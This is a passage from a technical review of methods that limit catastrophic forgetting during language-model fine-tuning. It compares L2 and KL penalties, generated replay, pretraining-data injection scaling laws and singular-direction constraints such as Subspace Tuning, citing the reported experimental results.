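An L2 penalty does not rely on stored directions that could become outdated. It also keeps the weights close to the point where a method such as EWC measured its importance values, so those values stay roughly accurate. Adding a weak L2 penalty to EWC could therefore help, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

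### Replay from the model's own text

A language model can generate text for replay that resembles its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, generated such text from the model before fine-tuning and penalized any change in the model's predictions on it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is an output penalty, as described in the previous section.

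Ordinary replay would instead train the model on its own text as if each token were the correct answer. The two objectives have the same gradient on average, but ordinary replay is noisier. For example, if the old model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new model still agrees, the KL penalty has a gradient of exactly zero. If ordinary replay draws the first token, its gradient with respect to the three output scores is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). These errors cancel only over many samples.

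Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of math. The KL penalty prevented almost all forgetting, and generated text worked as well as real pretraining text. Ordinary replay was almost as effective. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more, so restricting the weights alone did not protect the model from forgetting.

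They then taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a chip design language. They had no access to Llama's pretraining data, so they had the model generate text from only the marker that opens a document. The output resembled pretraining data and included research abstracts and code. Applying the KL penalty to this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on the pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. Ordinary replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar collection of text on top of Verilog.

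Generated replay can fall short when the old knowledge consists of many separate facts. In the biography test by Wang, Shang and colleagues, when generated text made up 10% of the data, Qwen kept 63 to 65% of the old facts, depending on the prompt, and the smaller Pythia kept 13 to 22%. Qwen kept 94% when real biographies were used instead. Generated replay covers only the people who appear in the generated text, and a weaker model may reproduce their details less reliably.

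#### Models with no room left

Marek and colleagues also found that when a model has almost no spare capacity, no penalty lets it improve on one task without getting worse at another. They pretrained a model with 6 million weights on English and Spanish text and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per weight, the model improved its Spanish without losing English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it had almost no spare capacity, and every gain in Spanish cost some English. A stronger KL penalty only reduced the loss in English by reducing the gain in Spanish.

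A lower learning rate also reduced forgetting, but the model needed more steps to learn the same amount. At low rates, the product of the learning rate and the number of steps was constant. By the early-stopping rule given earlier, this product sets the strength of the equivalent L2 penalty, so a lower learning rate doesn't act like a stronger weight penalty. It probably helps by avoiding large, noisy steps, which would explain why the benefit leveled off at low rates. With replay, the model forgot little even at a high learning rate.

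### Does replay help more after a larger shift?

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, provide the closest thing to a test of shift size in language models. They pretrained five models, with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, on general web text. In 1,500 runs, they then fine-tuned these models on 12 kinds of text, in amounts from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, mixing in 0 to 5% pretraining data. They stopped each run at its best validation loss on the new text and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on pretraining text.

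One formula fits the results to within about 0.5%:

rise in loss = A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D the number of fine-tuning tokens and p the proportion of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. B measures the strength of replay, because mixing in a proportion p has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times larger.

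The next table applies the fitted constants to the smallest model and the largest amount of fine-tuning text.

| Fine-tuning text | Rise in loss, no replay | Rise in loss, 1% replay | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated math problems | 1.82 | 0.12 | 93% |
| European Parliament debates | 1.48 | 0.22 | 85% |
| Scientific papers | 0.68 | 0.22 | 68% |
| Court opinions | 0.40 | 0.18 | 54% |
| Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.11 | 36% |

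Replay removes more loss, both in absolute terms and as a share, where there is more forgetting. The other seven kinds of text roughly follow this pattern. Replay had little effect on how well the models learned the new text. In a typical run, 1% replay amounted to only about 600,000 pretraining tokens.

Bethune and colleagues say that text far from the pretraining data causes more forgetting and benefits most from replay. They describe math as very different from the pretraining text and Wikipedia as similar, but they did not measure these differences. Some kinds of text may cause more forgetting simply because the model trains on them for longer before its validation loss stops falling.

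The study did not include a weight penalty, so its result may not apply to one. The best L2 penalty in the one-weight model removes a constant share of the damage, and a penalty becomes less accurate than replay when the weights move far.

Chakraborty and Raghavan's language-model runs, mentioned earlier, varied the kind of text but did not include an L2 penalty either.

### Direction and distance

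The damage from a weight change depends on its direction as well as its length, as the two-weight example in the first section showed. Several recent methods therefore control which directions the weights move in.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the damage from a change ΔW in a layer's weight matrix as the average squared change in the layer's output on old text, which is the average of ‖ΔWx‖² over the layer's inputs x. This estimate has the same form as Störk's formula in the first section. An L2 penalty doesn't depend on the inputs, so it penalizes a change that acts on a weak input as much as an equally large change that acts on a strong one.

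The calculation needs only the layer's inputs, not labels, so Wang, Zhang and colleagues run it on a public collection of general text. Their method, SVC, uses the resulting estimate to choose which directions may change. SVC builds on the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate channels. Each channel takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called the singular value, and outputs the result along one direction. The channels with the largest singular values have the strongest effect.

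When the same model was first fine-tuned separately on eight tasks with LoRA, the loss of math skill varied widely from task to task. When only the singular values were changed and every direction was kept fixed, the model retained its math skill more consistently but learned the new tasks less well. SVC therefore updates all the singular values but changes directions only in channels where the expected benefit is high relative to the estimated damage.

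#### Protecting the strongest channels

The methods in the next table divide a layer's input and output directions into strong ones, which belong to the channels with the largest singular values, and weak ones. A weight change can link either kind of input direction to either kind of output direction.

| Change in the weights | L2 penalty | Rotation-preserving fine-tuning | Subspace Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
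| Strong inputs to strong outputs | Penalized | Penalized | Blocked |
| Weak inputs to strong outputs | Penalized | Free | Blocked |
| Strong inputs to weak outputs | Penalized | Free | Blocked |
| Weak inputs to weak outputs | Penalized | Free | Free |

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalizes only changes that link strong inputs to strong outputs:

λ‖UᵀΔW V‖²

Here U and V contain the strongest output and input directions of the pretrained matrix, 768 of each by default. If they contain all the directions, the formula becomes a plain L2 penalty anchored at the pretrained weights. The method can therefore be compared directly with L2 by changing only the number of protected directions.

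Strong directions are protected because they overlap with the directions that are sensitive according to Fisher information. In the first attention layer of three models, a block covering 5% of the matrix contained about 20% of the squared gradient, which is four times its share but leaves about 80% outside the block.

The tested models were Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned on math. Results were similar across a middle range of the number of protected directions, but protecting too many, as the L2 penalty does, limited learning. The default penalty strength was λ = 1. At the same λ, penalizing every direction restrains the model more, so a weaker L2 penalty might do better than this comparison suggests. The L2 penalty needed 11% more computing time than ordinary fine-tuning, and the rotation-preserving method needed 6% more.

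The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were modest. The table shows average scores on six math benchmarks and on six benchmarks of other skills.

| | Llama-3.1-8B: math | Other skills | Qwen2.5-7B: math | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 43.3 | 37.8 | 52.7 |
| Rotation-preserving | 26.0 | 43.4 | 39.2 | 53.4 |

On Llama, math training improved the other skills too, so there was no average loss to prevent. On Qwen, the method recovered about half of a 1.4-point loss.

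#### Freezing almost everything

In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) go much further with Subspace Tuning, which blocks every change that involves the top 99% of singular directions. In a square matrix with 4,096 rows, this leaves 41 free directions on each side, so the free block has 41 × 41 numbers, or 0.01% of the matrix.

Blocking these changes in the gradient may not be enough, because the Adam optimizer rescales each weight's step separately and can turn a gradient that contains only free directions into a step that includes protected ones. Chavan and colleagues used four methods to fit a model with half a billion weights to eight short examples, then measured how much its loss rose on unrelated sentences.

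| Method | Share of weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98% | 13.0 |
| Block directions in the gradient | 69% | 0.72 |
| Block them in the gradient and in the total change | 0% | 3.28 |
| Block them in each final step | 0% | 0.13 |

All four methods fitted the examples almost perfectly, so equally good solutions for the new task can have very different side effects. Direction does not fully explain those differences, because the last two methods both stayed out of the protected directions, yet one did 25 times as much damage as the other. This may be because the weights moved different distances within the free directions, in which case distance still matters.

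In the main tests, Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights on science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on general benchmarks by 30 to 40 points at every size. With Subspace Tuning, the drop was smaller in larger models, at about one point for those with 8 billion weights or more. The models also learned the new task better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on general text was two to four times smaller.

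A fixed set of free directions can eventually limit learning, so the method can recompute the strong directions from the current weights during training. Recomputing them every 10 steps helped the model learn but lowered its scores on the general benchmarks by another 3 to 5 points. Users of an L2 penalty face the same choice, since its anchor can stay at the pretrained weights or move with the model.

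Chavan and colleagues also tried a KL penalty on the model's outputs. A weak penalty did not stop forgetting, and a strong one blocked learning without preserving the old skills. This seems to contradict Marek and colleagues, but Chavan and colleagues used the reverse KL divergence, which weights differences by the new model's probabilities, while Marek and colleagues used the forward version on text that resembles pretraining data.

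They did not test an L2 penalty. They varied model size and the amount of new data, up to 45,000 examples, but not how much the new data differed from the old.

### The angle between tasks

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, does vary the size of the shift directly. He measures it as the smallest angle θ between the directions that two tasks' gradients span, and proposes that forgetting in LoRA follows

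forgetting = α(1 − cos²θ) + β.

In synthetic tasks with chosen angles, the fitted values were α = 1.93 and β = −0.07, and the correlation with measured forgetting was 0.994. The formula predicts the most forgetting when the tasks are perpendicular, whereas in the linear models of Evron and colleagues, forgetting disappears at 90°.

Steele's derivation does not resolve the conflict. It shows that one source of forgetting vanishes when the tasks are perpendicular, which suggests less forgetting. But he treats the formula as an empirical pattern and suggests that more distinct tasks were also easier to forget in his experiments.

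The evidence from real data is weaker. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a pretrained vision transformer, larger angles went with less forgetting (correlation −0.51). When Steele analyzed each layer separately, six of seven showed the predicted relationship, with an overall correlation of 0.53. He attributes the difference to task difficulty, since tasks that looked similar to the pretrained model were also easier. He also trained RoBERTa, a language model, on five text tasks in sequence, but mainly compared adapter sizes. Forgetting was 8.8, 11.1 and 10.8 points at adapter ranks 4, 8 and 16.

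The formula suggests that an L2 penalty would have more forgetting to prevent when tasks are further apart, while the linear theory suggests that at the largest angles it would mostly slow learning. Steele's angle experiment did not include a penalty, so it cannot show which is right. He tested EWC only on the CIFAR-100 tasks, with rank-8 adapters, where it reduced forgetting from 13.5 to 9.0 points and raised final accuracy from 86.0% to 90.3%. Reducing the rank to 4 without a penalty worked about as well, with 8.6 points of forgetting and 90.2% accuracy.
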